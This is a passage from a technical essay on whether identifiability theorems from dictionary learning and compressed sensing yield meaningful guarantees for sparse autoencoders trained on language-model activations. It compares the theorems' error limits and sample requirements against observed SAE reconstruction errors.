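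*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports an explained variance of about 0.892 for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active atoms across a batch). At the corresponding reconstruction error, the bound is useful only if σ_min is above 0.66. A typical random set of atoms meets this condition when k is less than about 6 per cent of d.

Making codes denser does not solve the problem. In *Beyond SAEs*, raising k from 32 to 128 halves the unexplained variance but also lowers σ_min, and the bound gets worse. The error floor that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 also falls too slowly as k rises. At k = 32 the floor is 0.20, while the largest useful FVU for a typical random set in 4,096 dimensions is 0.19. The corresponding values are 0.19 and 0.18 at k = 50, and 0.17 and 0.12 at k = 200. If the floor is right, no dictionary width would make the bound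 useful at those settings, although GPT-4's actual dimension is unknown.

The factor of 2 in these bounds is arguably too conservative, because it allows for two residuals that point in opposite directions. If the true code reconstructs the activation exactly, only the SAE's residual remains and the bound halves, to 0.60 in the small case and 0.68 in the large one. Both bounds would then be informative for a typical set.

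But this requires every activation to be an exact sum of k atoms from the dictionary. The multistep encoder finds almost exact codes for noiseless synthetic data, but it still leaves a large error on Pythia-160M. Exact codes may exist there, but nobody has found them. A comparison between two training runs also has two residuals, one from each run, however the data was generated.

In the large case, 2ε is 1.15, so the reconstruction error alone would make the bound vacuous even if the atoms were orthogonal. In the small case, 2ε is 0.81, and dividing by σ_min to account for the overlap among 80 typical atoms raises the bound above 1. Getting it below 1 at the same error would require reducing k from 40 to 13 or increasing d from 768 to about 2,300. With near-duplicate atoms, the dictionary becomes the main obstacle, because at a cosine of 0.97 the bound would be vacuous even for an SAE that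 explained 99 per cent of the variance.

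## What do theorems about learned dictionaries require?

The bounds so far compare two codes over a known dictionary. An SAE must also learn its dictionary, so we need a different theorem that establishes when the data determine D. Such a theorem requires the data to contain the atoms in enough different combinations to separate them, and the reconstruction error to be so small that no other set of atoms could fit equally well.

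Three theorems about learned dictionaries have explicit constants. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem applies to any dictionary that fits the data, and Nelson and colleagues' theorem applies to any two SAEs. *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proves that a common training objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary.

### Any dictionary that fits

Garfinkle and Hillar start from noiseless vectors Dz with k-sparse codes z. Their theorem requires a collection of supports of size k in which each atom belongs to exactly r supports and is the only atom common to those r. For example, placing the m atoms in a circle and taking every run of k neighbours gives m supports and r = k. If k = √m, placing the atoms in a square grid and taking its rows and columns gives 2k supports and r = 2.

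For each of these supports, the data must include more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) codes, and any k of those codes must be linearly independent. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. Suppose another dictionary D′ with m atoms also has k-sparse codes that reproduce every vector Dz to within ε. If ε < L₂/C₁, then after reordering and rescaling, every atom of D′ lies within C₁ε of its counterpart in D. L₂ is the smallest singular value of any submatrix formed by two atoms of D, divided by √2.

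The constant C₁ comes from two steps of the proof. The first is a pigeonhole argument. D′ has only C(m, k) possible supports, so among more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) codes on a support S, at least k must share a support S′ in D′. Their k data vectors span the same subspace as the atoms in S and lie close to the span of the atoms in S′, so the two subspaces nearly coincide. This step multiplies the error by 1/L, where L is 1/√k times the smallest singular value over any k data vectors on S.

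The second step isolates single atoms. The r supports that contain a given atom share nothing else, so their spans intersect only along that atom's direction, and the matching spans in D′ must intersect nearby. For atoms of length one, this step multiplies the error by

C₂ = (r + 1)/(1 − ξ),

where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the spans of different supports tilt towards each other. Combining the steps gives C₁ = C₂/L.

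The theorem is unusually general because even D may violate the spark condition, as long as the atoms in any two supports of the collection are linearly independent.

### The permitted error

To find the largest error the theorem could ever permit, suppose that the atoms are orthonormal (which is impossible when m exceeds d) and that every data vector has length one. Then L₂ = 1/√2 and ξ = 0. L is largest when the k data vectors are orthogonal, which gives 1/√k. Finally, r is at least 2 when k is above 1, since one support cannot isolate an atom. The condition becomes

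ε < (1/√2)/(3√k),

which is 0.037 for k = 40 and 0.033 for k = 50. The observed errors are 0.41 in the small case and about 0.57 in the large one, so they exceed the limit by factors of 11 and 17. Put differently, the small case would need an FVU below 0.14 per cent, and it has 16.6 per cent.

Strictly, ε limits the distance between the two dictionaries' reconstructions. If the true codes also leave a residual, the length of each residual can be at most ε/2. Garfinkle and Hillar also prove a bound for the codes, but it replaces L₂ with the corresponding value over 2k atoms, which lowers the limit to 0.0059 in the small case.

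The permitted error is smaller for realistic dictionaries. The smallest angle between two subspaces, each spanned by 40 random atoms in 768 dimensions, is typically about 64 degrees. That makes ξ at least 0.44 and, together with the coherence of a random dictionary, roughly halves the permitted error to 0.019. A pair of near-duplicate atoms with a cosine of 0.97 lowers L₂ from 0.71 to 0.12 and the permitted error to 0.0065, even if all the other atoms are orthogonal.

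Some limit on the error is unavoidable. At k = 1 with orthonormal atoms, the theorem permits errors up to 0.71, and Garfinkle and Hillar show that this limit is exact. A rival atom halfway between two true atoms can replace both, and it is 0.71 away from each. The drop from 0.71 to 0.037 at k = 40 comes entirely from the factor 3√k, and Garfinkle and Hillar leave open how much of that drop is necessary.

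### Too many samples, and too many for the constant

With the circular arrangement, the theorem requires m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m samples, which is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ in the small case and about 2 × 10²⁴³ in the large case. The SAE in the small case was trained on 5.12 × 10⁸ tokens. The circular arrangement also has r = k, which lowers the permitted error in the small case from 0.037 to 0.0027. A collection with r = 2 needs fewer supports, but each support still needs about 10⁹⁸ codes.

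A sample of that size also makes C₁ much worse. We can't tell from the pigeonhole argument which k codes share a rival support, so L has to be a minimum over every choice of k codes. By a packing argument, any 10⁹⁸ codes of length one in a 40-dimensional space must include two within 0.007 of each other. This pair alone reduces the permitted error from 0.037 to below 0.0002.

Random codes are far worse. Given any 39 of them, another random code lies within a small distance t of the hyperplane they span with probability about 5t. The closest of 10⁹⁸ codes is therefore about 10⁻⁹⁹ from that hyperplane, which reduces the permitted error to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

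The theorem's error tolerance shrinks as the dataset grows. This must be an artefact of the proof, because extra data can only rule out more alternative dictionaries.

Garfinkle and Hillar do not settle how many samples are necessary, but they suggest a probabilistic version of the pigeonhole argument. k codes may share a rival support long before the sample is large enough to guarantee it, just as two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday. In simulations with small collections of supports, their argument almost always succeeded once the sample passed a small fraction of the theoretical count. The fraction would have to be about 10⁻⁹³ to help in the small case. They also note that the theorem assumes worst-case noise, and that random noise in high dimensions may do much less damage.

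Counting only the supports that the rival dictionary uses also lowers the number of codes required. Garfinkle and Hillar note that a practical amount of data is enough if the number of these supports grows only polynomially. If the rival uses R supports, each support in the collection needs more than 39R codes. A collection with r = 2 has at least 205 supports, so the total is at least about 8,000R. With 512 million tokens, R could be at most about 64,000, and each exact set of 40 atoms would have to recur about 8,000 times on average, which seems unlikely for language. Even then, each support in the collection would have about 2.5 million codes. If these were random, some set of 40 would be linearly dependent to within about 10⁻⁷, and the permitted error would be around 3 × 10⁻⁹.

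The theorem's guarantee also depends on the width of the SAE, which matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has. If the true dictionary has m atoms, no smaller dictionary can fit the data within the permitted error. If the SAE has m′ > m atoms, the theorem guarantees the recovery of only m − (r − 1)(m′ − m) true atoms. With r = 40, each surplus atom lowers that number by 39, so 106 surplus atoms are enough to reduce the guarantee to zero for a true dictionary of 4,096 atoms. With r = 2, the guarantee reaches zero only when the SAE is twice as wide as the true dictionary.

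### Matching two SAEs

Nelson and colleagues avoid assumptions about a true dictionary by comparing two trained SAEs with each other. Their Theorem 3.6 has four main conditions:

- In each SAE, the restricted isometry condition holds at some level δ below one on the union of any two supports that occur in the data.
- Every atom is the only one shared by some pair of occurring supports.
- The codes on each support are diverse, in a sense that the constant ζ measures.
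- Both SAEs reconstruct every input, not just the average one, to within ε.

The proof matches supports before it matches atoms. Take k inputs that share a support S in one SAE and a support T in the other. Their two sets of reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the span of S must be close to the span of T. More precisely, the sine of the largest angle between the two spans is at most

η = 2√k·ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)),

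where ζ is the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the k codes. Similar codes say little about the subspace they come from, so a small ζ makes the bound weak.

If two supports in the first SAE share only atom i, their partners in the second SAE must also share exactly one atom. If they shared none, the isometry condition would keep their spans too far apart to both pass near atom i. If they shared two or more, their spans would overlap more than those of the original supports. The one shared atom is the counterpart of atom i, and repeating this for every atom matches the two dictionaries up to order and sign.

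The last step carries the agreement over to the codes, using essentially the inequality for two runs with different dictionaries. Write α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) and ρ = (1 + 2/α)η. For inputs of length at most one, matched atoms differ by at most 2ρ, and the codes differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k·ρ(1 + ε)/(1 − δ).

The matching works only if ρ is at most √(1 − δ)/4, which limits the error to

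ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)).

With perfect isometry, δ is 0 and α is 1. If the codes have length at most one, ζ is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the k codes are orthogonal. The limit is then 1/(24√k), or 0.0066 in the small case and 0.0059 in the large one. The observed error in the small case is about 62 times this limit. Setting δ to 0.75, a typical distortion for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, lowers the limit to 0.001.

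An SAE that met the limit might still get a vacuous bound. At ε = 0.0066, the theorem allows matched atoms to differ by 0.5 and codes by 3.2, which is more than twice the distance between two unit-length codes that share no atoms. The bound on the codes falls below 1 only when ε is below 0.0021, which corresponds to an FVU of about 0.0004 per cent.

### The diversity constant

Those limits assume that ζ is 1. The theorem instead derives ζ from the assumption that the data's codes on each support fill a region of positive volume, where their probability density stays above some positive number.

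The k codes must be diverse but must also share a support in the other SAE. The other SAE could divide the region among as many as C(m, k) supports, so at least one piece has at least 1/C(m, k) of the volume. A lemma shows that a piece of that size contains k reasonably diverse codes. For the small case, we take δ = 0 and let the region be the whole unit ball, the largest region available to codes of length at most one. The lemma then gives the following estimate.

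1. The unit ball in 40 dimensions has a volume of 3.6 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by the 3.2 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports leaves a piece of volume 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵.
2. The lemma allows codes up to length 2. Inside a ball of that radius, the points within t of a hyperplane through the centre have a total volume of about 10⁴·t. The piece is too big to fit in such a slab if t is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. One can therefore pick 40 codes from the piece in turn, each more than t away from the span of those already picked.
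3. The determinant of these 40 codes is greater than t⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁵⁸. It is also the product of their 40 singular values, none of which exceeds 2√40 ≈ 12.6. The smallest one is therefore at least t⁴⁰/12.6³⁹, which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁰¹. (The lemma then halves this value, which hardly matters.)
4. Multiplying by 0.0066 gives a permitted reconstruction error of about 10⁻⁴⁴⁰³.

Much of this loss comes from the way the lemma estimates ζ. If the other SAE used just one support for the entire ball, the same steps would give a ζ of about 10⁻⁵⁴¹, even though the ball contains 40 orthogonal codes with ζ = 1. But a sharper calculation would still not give a useful guarantee, because volume alone cannot rule out an SAE that cuts the ball into 3 × 10⁹⁶ thin wedges and uses a different support for each. Any 40 codes from one wedge would lie almost in a hyperplane, with ζ below 10⁻⁹⁵. A useful value of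 ζ would require an argument that real encoders do not divide their inputs this way. As in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, the guarantee is weak because the other SAE might use so many supports.

Theorem 3.6 shows that the disagreement between two SAEs tends to zero as ε does, with δ, k and the data distribution held fixed. This is a limit, so it would be unfair to read the theorem as a numerical guarantee. The same caution applies to the abstract, where Nelson and colleagues conclude that the approximate isometry they measure makes the codes of trained SAEs "near-identifiable". At an error of 0.41, the theorem does not bound how much two SAEs can disagree.

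The limit also fails if every input has length exactly one, as in their training recipe. As ε shrinks, the lengths of the reconstructions approach one, so the codes on each support are confined to a thin shell whose volume shrinks along with ε. The lemma's ζ is proportional to the 40th power of that volume, so the permitted error shrinks much faster than ε, and no value of ε satisfies the condition. Measuring diversity within the shell would probably fix this.

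Nelson and colleagues added the volume assumption because their original diversity assumption was too weak. They found the problem after the paper's acceptance, while formalising the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original assumption provided k diverse codes with a common support in one SAE, but the proof also needs the inputs behind those codes to share a support in the other. The Lean proof covers the matching of supports and atoms, the explicit error bounds, and the existence of k diverse codes that also share a support in the other SAE. It assumes that every large enough piece of the region contains k diverse codes. The volume argument that justifies this assumption and determines the value of ζ is proved on paper but not in Lean.

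### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Theorem 3.2 in the same paper, the result that a shared dictionary does not guarantee shared codes, covers any continuous encoder. To prove it, Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary with four atoms in one plane. Two of them are perpendicular, say (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other two lie between them, say (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). Either pair can produce any vector in the plane. For example, (1, 1) is the sum of the perpendicular atoms, or 0.745 times the sum of the other two. If a code uses k − 2 further atoms outside the plane, an encoder can switch pairs without changing the reconstruction or the sparsity. Requiring non-negative coefficients does not rule out either pair in this example.

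The theorem therefore rules out any general argument that a stable dictionary must have stable codes. It proves only that a stable dictionary with unstable codes exists, so it does not establish that trained SAEs are unstable. The dictionary in the proof is also very unusual, because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which in the small case would be 40 of the 768 dimensions. But the ambiguity needs only four atoms in a plane, and features arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week, would provide them.

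### A local minimum near the truth

Gribonval and colleagues study the objective that dictionary-learning software commonly minimises, which is half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. This resembles the loss of a standard ReLU SAE, except that the coefficients are found by exact minimisation rather than computed by an encoder. In their model of the data, each input combines k atoms drawn uniformly at random, with uncorrelated coefficients and bounded noise. They prove that, with enough samples, the objective very probably has a local minimum close to the true dictionary.

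Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that training reaches that minimum or that there are no others, so two training runs could end in different minima without contradicting the theorem.

One of the theorem's three limits on k is that the cumulative coherence over k atoms must be at most 1/4. An ideal dictionary meets this condition up to k = 7 in the small case and k = 16 in the large one, while a random dictionary meets it only up to k = 1 in the small case and about k = 2 in the large one. Another limit is that k must be at most m/(16(‖D‖ + 1)²), where ‖D‖ is the largest singular value of the whole dictionary. Since ‖D‖ is at least √(m/d), k can be at most 23 in the small case and 226 in the large one.

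The remaining condition fails for every dictionary of either size. It requires

E[a²] / (M·E|a|) > 84(‖D‖ + 1)·kq / (1 − 2μ₁(k)),

where a is a nonzero coefficient, M is the greatest length of a code, μ₁(k) is the cumulative coherence over k atoms, and q is very nearly the root mean square cosine between atoms. The left-hand side never exceeds 1, and it is only 1/√k when all the coefficients are equal. The right-hand side is at least 9.7 in the small case and 22 in the large case, even with one active atom. A dictionary with a million atoms would need about 106,000 dimensions to satisfy the condition at k = 1.

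Gribonval and colleagues say this condition limits m to the order of d², and they suspect that it is an artefact of using coherence in the proof. Both cases have far fewer than d² atoms, so they would pass on scaling alone, but they fail because of the factor 84.

The length of the noise must be less than λ, which can be at most a quarter of the smallest nonzero coefficient. The smallest of k coefficients is at most 1/√k of the code's length, so the relative error must be below 1/(4√k), or about 4 per cent for k = 40. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem gives a similar limit, although the two proofs have little in common.

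| Theorem, with the most favourable constants | Limit on ε | Small case (observed 0.41) | Large case (about 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkle and Hillar, r = 2 | 0.24/√k | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| Nelson and colleagues, δ = 0 and ζ = 1 | 0.042/√k | 0.0066 | 0.0059 |
| Gribonval and colleagues | 0.25/√k | 0.040 | 0.035 |

All three limits shrink as 1/√k, so a sparser code would raise them, but not enough. Even at k = 1, Gribonval and colleagues' limit is only 0.25, well below the observed errors.

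They also allow for outliers, inputs that have nothing to do with the dictionary. In the small case, the general version of that guarantee requires the outliers' total squared length to be less than a hundred-millionth of that of the other inputs. For dictionaries that span the whole space, they prove an alternative limit that does not tighten as the required accuracy increases.

### Is the amount of data the obstacle?

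Gribonval and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of d·m³ samples, which is 5 × 10¹³ in the small case and 4 × 10²¹ in the large one. The constants in the proof multiply these figures by more than a billion. A pigeonhole argument requires far more samples, but even without the constants, the theorem requires about 100,000 times the small case's training data.

Other theorems need much less. Gribonval and colleagues tabulate earlier results, including a combinatorial one by Aharon and colleagues and polynomial-time algorithms by Arora and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues. The next table gives values for several of these formulas, with all unknown constants set to one and the lowest possible coherence in the sparsity limits. These values are only rough orders of magnitude.

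| Result | Samples, small case | Samples, large case | Largest k, small and large case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkle and Hillar | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ | 2 × 10²⁴³ | below half the spark |
| Aharon and colleagues | 10⁹⁸ | 10²³⁷ | below half the spark |
| Gribonval and colleagues | 5 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²¹ | none |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 10⁸ | 10¹³ | 2 and 3 |
| Arora and colleagues | 5 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 and 8 |

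Under the theorem in the last row, the small case's 512 million tokens would be plenty, and the large case would need about as many tokens as OpenAI used for its 16-million-atom SAE. But that theorem covers only about five active atoms in the small case and eight in the large one. The theorems that allow k = 40 or 50 all need impossible amounts of data.

Experiments suggest that the true data requirement is modest, at least for complete dictionaries, which have as many atoms as dimensions.

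*Local identifiability of l₁-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) proves that, without noise, on the order of m·log m samples are enough to decide whether the true dictionary is a local minimum, where m is the number of atoms. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) reports simulations with 25 to 70 atoms, all with pairwise cosines of 0.5, in which the true dictionary had an even chance of being a local minimum at about 16.5m + 63 samples. If this linear trend held up to 4,096 atoms, about 68,000 samples would give the same chance. SAEs may need many more samples because their dictionaries are overcomplete and their data are noisy, but they have thousands of times that number.

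The strict limits on k may also come partly from requiring exact recovery. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) has an exact recovery result for equal coefficients that requires k to be below 1/(2μ). With the lowest possible coherence, that limit is 15 in the small case and 32 in the large one. For approximate recovery, the paper's analysis suggests that k could grow in proportion to 1/μ². Up to an unknown constant factor, this is about 950 and 4,100 for dictionaries with the lowest possible coherence, and about 28 and 80 for random ones.

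The same paper's condition for white Gaussian noise is far looser. Identification remains possible at signal-to-noise ratios of the order of k/d. In the small case that is 0.05, which corresponds to noise with a norm more than four times that of the signal, again up to a constant. This noise spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, so little of it falls along any one atom. The limits of a few per cent are stricter because they have to hold even for residuals that point in the worst possible direction.

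## Do guarantees for typical inputs and typical errors do better?

Most of the limits so far must hold for every set of k active atoms and for a residual that points in the most damaging direction. An ordinary token may have neither the worst set of atoms nor the worst residual. Average-case guarantees may fail on a small share of inputs, but they allow many more active features and much larger errors. They also need probability assumptions about supports, atoms and residuals, which a trained SAE may violate.

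### Counting the supports that survive

The sharpest average-case results are for ℓ1 minimisation on exact data and rely on a geometric argument. The codes whose absolute coefficients add up to at most 1 form a polytope in m dimensions with 2m corners, one for each atom and sign. Codes with a given support of size k and given signs lie on the face with the k corresponding corners. The dictionary projects this polytope down to d dimensions.

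Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, use the fact that each face of the polytope corresponds to one support and sign pattern. If a face stays on the surface after projection, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every code with that support and those signs, whatever the sizes of the coefficients. If the face ends up in the interior, ℓ1 minimisation fails because another combination of atoms produces the same vector with a smaller ℓ1 norm. The share of faces that stay on the surface is therefore the share of supports and sign patterns that ℓ1 minimisation recovers.

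For random dictionaries with far more atoms than dimensions, Donoho and Tanner derive two thresholds:

k ≈ d / (2 ln(m/d)) for most supports,

k ≈ d / (2e ln(m/(d√π))) for all supports.

Below the first threshold, the fraction of lost faces tends to zero as the problem grows, and above it the fraction is substantial. Below the second threshold, the number of lost faces tends to zero. These thresholds are called phase transitions because the change is abrupt.

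In the large case, m/d is 244 and its logarithm is 5.50, so the first formula gives k ≈ 372. The second formula, which covers all supports, gives 153, but solving Donoho and Tanner's exact equations gives 107. They note that this formula approaches the exact threshold slowly from above. The small case has only 5.3 atoms per dimension, too few for either formula to be accurate: the formulas give 229 and 128, while the exact thresholds are 182 and 45.

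| Guarantee for a random dictionary, exact data | Small case (uses k = 40) | Large case (uses k = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| All supports, coherence | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| All supports, restricted isometry (best version) | 9 | 31 |
| All supports, Rudelson and Vershynin's argument | 11 | 38 |
| All supports, polytopes | 45 | 107 |
| All supports, polytopes, non-negative codes | 59 | 119 |
| Most supports, polytopes | 182 | 373 |
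| Most supports, polytopes, non-negative codes | 243 | 421 |
| Unique sparsest code, found by exhaustive search (d/2) | 384 | 2,048 |

Both SAE examples now pass even the test for all supports. In the small example, Cai and Zhang's restricted isometry condition fails at k = 40, but ℓ1 minimisation over a random dictionary of that size very probably still recovers every 40-sparse code, so the failure reflects a limit of the proof technique.

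The margin in the small case is thin, and the thresholds describe the limit of infinitely large problems. Donoho and Tanner's bound for finite sizes multiplies an exponentially small term by (m + 3)⁵. At k = 40 the exponential term is roughly 10⁻³⁰ and (m + 3)⁵ is 10¹⁸, so the expected number of lost faces still appears to be far below one. The large case leaves no such doubt at k = 50.

The thresholds for all supports are also only lower limits on what ℓ1 minimisation can do. *Living on the edge* (2013) notes that nobody had yet proved that a sharp transition exists in this case, let alone located it. Donoho and Tanner regard the threshold for most supports as the relevant one in practice, because experiments can't measure the threshold for all supports. Random sampling has almost no chance of finding one bad support among 10⁹⁶.

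Experiments closely match the threshold for most supports. Donoho and Tanner ran 44,000 trials with 10,000 atoms in 10 to 100 dimensions, drawing k active atoms at random and checking whether linear programming found them. The success rate fell from high to low near the predicted k. Greedy methods may have a similar limit. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) describes a simulation of stepwise regression, which adds one variable at a time, with 200 candidate variables. The error jumped at roughly the same threshold, although the theory does not cover that method.

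None of these thresholds allows for a residual. Donoho and colleagues tested noisy data in 2006, in a section titled "Excessive pessimism?". Their dictionary joined two orthonormal bases, the standard one and a Hadamard basis, whose entries all have the same magnitude. They drew codes with one, two or three active atoms and normally distributed coefficients, added random noise of known length, and repeated this 30,000 times. The error of ℓ1 minimisation grew in proportion to the noise, as the theorem guarantees, but stayed far below the theoretical bound. Nearly all of the recovered code's energy lay on the true support. The greedy algorithm did somewhat worse and began to fail to recover the true support at high noise, where its theorem no longer applied.

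Those trials used at most three active atoms, so they could show only that the stability constants are loose. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad, 2009) tested every method with up to 30 active atoms, on a dictionary of the same kind with 512 atoms in 256 dimensions. Its guarantees for that dictionary stop at k = 5 active atoms, but the errors of ℓ1 minimisation and of the greedy algorithm rose gradually, with no collapse after k = 5. The exception was thresholding, which scores every atom once, keeps the k highest and then fits their coefficients. Of the tested methods, thresholding is the closest to a TopK encoder.

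### Why a one-step encoder is worse off

An SAE's encoder scores all the atoms in one step, so it can't try a set of atoms, compute the residual and revise its choice. ℓ1 minimisation and greedy algorithms can, and most of the guarantees above depend on that ability.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that, under two assumptions, a sparse autoencoder's encoder can't always produce the best available codes. They call the difference between its codes and the best ones the amortisation gap, because the encoder saves computation by learning one function for all inputs. The theorem assumes that the data include all codes with up to k ≥ 2 active features, and that compressed sensing could recover these codes exactly. The encoder's m scores are linear functions of only d numbers, so they lie in a d-dimensional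 subspace of the m-dimensional space of codes. Applying the same simple function to each score separately can't move every point of that subspace to its correct sparse code, so the gap is never zero.

The theorem does not give the size of the gap. In tests with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features, O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders to predict the true codes, and networks with a hidden layer outperformed the SAE's encoder once they had enough compute. More expressive encoders also found more interpretable features in GPT-2.

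*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions d needed for linear recovery. Each feature must have one fixed probe vector whose inner product with the activation gives that feature's coefficient to within some tolerance, for every k-sparse code with coefficients between −1 and 1. Up to constants that depend on the tolerance, d must be at least k² ln(m/k)/ln k, and k² ln m is enough. With those constants set to one, the large case would need between 6,300 and 34,500 dimensions, and the small case between 2,000 and 13,300. The corresponding figures for nonlinear recovery were 495 and 185.

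Sufficiency follows because k active atoms can't change any score by more than the tolerance if every cosine is below the tolerance divided by k. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of inner products between probes and atoms. Its rank is at most d, and a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. This holds for every large enough subset of features, so large entries are common. Some probe must then respond to at least k other features with the same sign, and activating those features together produces a false reading.

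The proof of the lower bound covers only tolerances above k^(3/2)·√(5/m), which is 0.79 in the large case and 8.8 in the small one. A tolerance of 8.8 is useless for coefficients no greater than 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound in the small case. The quadratic growth in k still indicates how the requirement scales.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and an activation function to each probe barely helps. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) concludes from this that the linear limits apply to standard SAEs. A TopK encoder differs slightly because its cut-off varies with the input, but it still ranks each atom by a single linear score. Vompa adds that a transformer can implement iterative decoding internally, so a language model could use features packed too densely for an SAE to read.

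The encoder's vectors, or probes, need not equal the decoder's atoms, and coherence ignores this freedom. Garg and colleagues construct examples in which the atoms are highly correlated with one another but every feature is still linearly readable. This requires only that each probe be nearly orthogonal to the other features' atoms. But probes that separate near-duplicate atoms amplify noise. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.97, a probe that responds fully to one and not at all to the other must be at least 4.1 times as long as an atom, and it amplifies noise in proportion to its length.

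### Random supports and one-step encoders

The quadratic requirement comes from the worst support, so it should be weaker for random supports. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove results for both worst-case and random supports, for an encoder that uses the transpose of the dictionary, an offset and a ReLU. Their codes are binary (each feature is either fully on or off), and the encoder only has to find the right support.

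They give an exact criterion for success on every support. The encoder succeeds on all codes with up to k active features if and only if, for each atom, its k largest positive cosines with other atoms and the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative ones add up to less than 1. Unlike restricted isometry, this is easy to check, by sorting each atom's cosines. If all cosines have the smallest possible size, the criterion gives k = 15 in the small case and 32 in the large one, the same limits as coherence. Because the criterion is exact, the encoder fails on at least one support with one more feature. A pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.97 reduces k to 1 in any realistic dictionary.

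For random supports, where each feature is active independently with the same probability, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that k can be of order d/ln m. That is far better than √d for large problems, but the constants matter. If all atoms are used equally and μ is the coherence, their condition for a failure rate of 1 per cent is

k ≤ d · (1/(8 ln(200m)) − μ/6).

With the lowest possible coherence, this allows about 3 active features in the small case and 16 in the large one. These sizes are too small for the average-case theorem's better growth rate to make up for the constants in its proof, so it guarantees less than the worst-case theorem for the same ideal dictionary. With the coherence of a random dictionary, the right-hand side is negative in both cases.

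Vompa's bound treats random dictionaries directly. It takes a fixed support and asks how often a random draw of the dictionary and coefficients disturbs any score by more than a tolerance t. Without noise, a failure rate of at most δ requires

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ) / t².

If all active coefficients equal 1, a tolerance of 0.5 separates active from inactive features. With δ at 1 per cent, the bound allows k = 7 in the small case and 26 in the large one. The SAEs' actual sparsities would need about 4,400 and 7,600 dimensions, respectively.

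| Guarantee for a one-step encoder, equal coefficients, no residual | Small case (uses k = 40) | Large case (uses k = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Every support, random dictionary | at most 4 | at most 7 |
| Every support, ideal dictionary (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | 15 | 32 |
| 99% of random supports, ideal dictionary (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | about 3 | about 16 |
| 99% success on a fixed support, random dictionary (Vompa) | 7 | 26 |

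These are sufficient conditions with conservative constants. In simulations with up to 4,096 atoms and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a normal approximation to the interference predicted failure rates well when failures were rare. We can use the same approximation to estimate directly how a TopK encoder would behave with random atoms.

Each active atom adds a small random amount to every other atom's score, and together these amounts have a standard deviation of 1/√d times the length of the code. In the small case, each of the 40 equal coefficients is 4.4 standard deviations above zero. The highest of the 4,056 inactive scores is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above zero, while interference pulls the lowest active score down to about 2.2. The two groups overlap, so the encoder gets about four of the 40 features wrong. In the large case, equal coefficients are nine standard deviations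 above zero, so the encoder nearly always finds all 50.

However, equal coefficients are the easy case. If the coefficients follow the positive half of a normal distribution, the encoder can't distinguish the weaker ones from spurious scores, and it gets about 18 of 40 wrong in the small case and 17 of 50 in the large one. The errors mostly involve small coefficients, so they harm reconstruction less than they harm the list of active features. Vompa reports that coefficients in language models decay strongly, and that this favours methods that subtract each feature's contribution before looking for the next. ℓ1 minimisation on exact data does not have this weakness, because its success depends only on the support and the signs.

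A learned encoder could do better than the transpose of a random dictionary, particularly if it uses information about which features occur together. But the estimate suggests that a one-step encoder would have difficulty in the small case even with a known dictionary, random atoms and noiseless data.

### Residuals that point in a random direction

When the noise is random, most of it does no harm to the code. Suppose that x = Dz + w, where w is white noise, meaning that it has the same variance σ² in every direction. Its expected squared length is dσ². If an oracle reveals the support, one can find the coefficients by least squares, and only the part of w that lies in the span of the k active atoms affects them. Ben-Haim and colleagues give the resulting expected squared error as σ² times the trace of (DₛᵀDₛ)⁻¹, where Dₛ contains just the active atoms. If these overlap little, the trace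 is close to k, so the relative error in the code is about

ε · √(k/d).

In the small case that is 0.41 × √(40/768) ≈ 0.09, and in the large case 0.57 × √(50/4,096) ≈ 0.06. The worst-case bounds for a typical set of atoms were 1.20 and 1.36. Knowing the support does not fully explain this improvement. Ben-Haim and colleagues point out that if an adversary placed all the noise inside the active span, even the oracle's error would be of the same order as the noise.

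Real algorithms have to find the support. For an ℓ1-penalised method, Ben-Haim and colleagues prove that the error exceeds ε√(k/d) by a factor of at most

√3 + 3√(2(1 + α) ln(m − k)),

where a larger α makes the guarantee more likely to hold. Even as α approaches zero, this factor is 14 in the small case and 17.5 in the large one, which gives errors of 1.30 and 1.11. The bound is vacuous again. Its conditions fail too, since it requires k below 1/(3μ), or at most 10 and 21 for ideal dictionaries.

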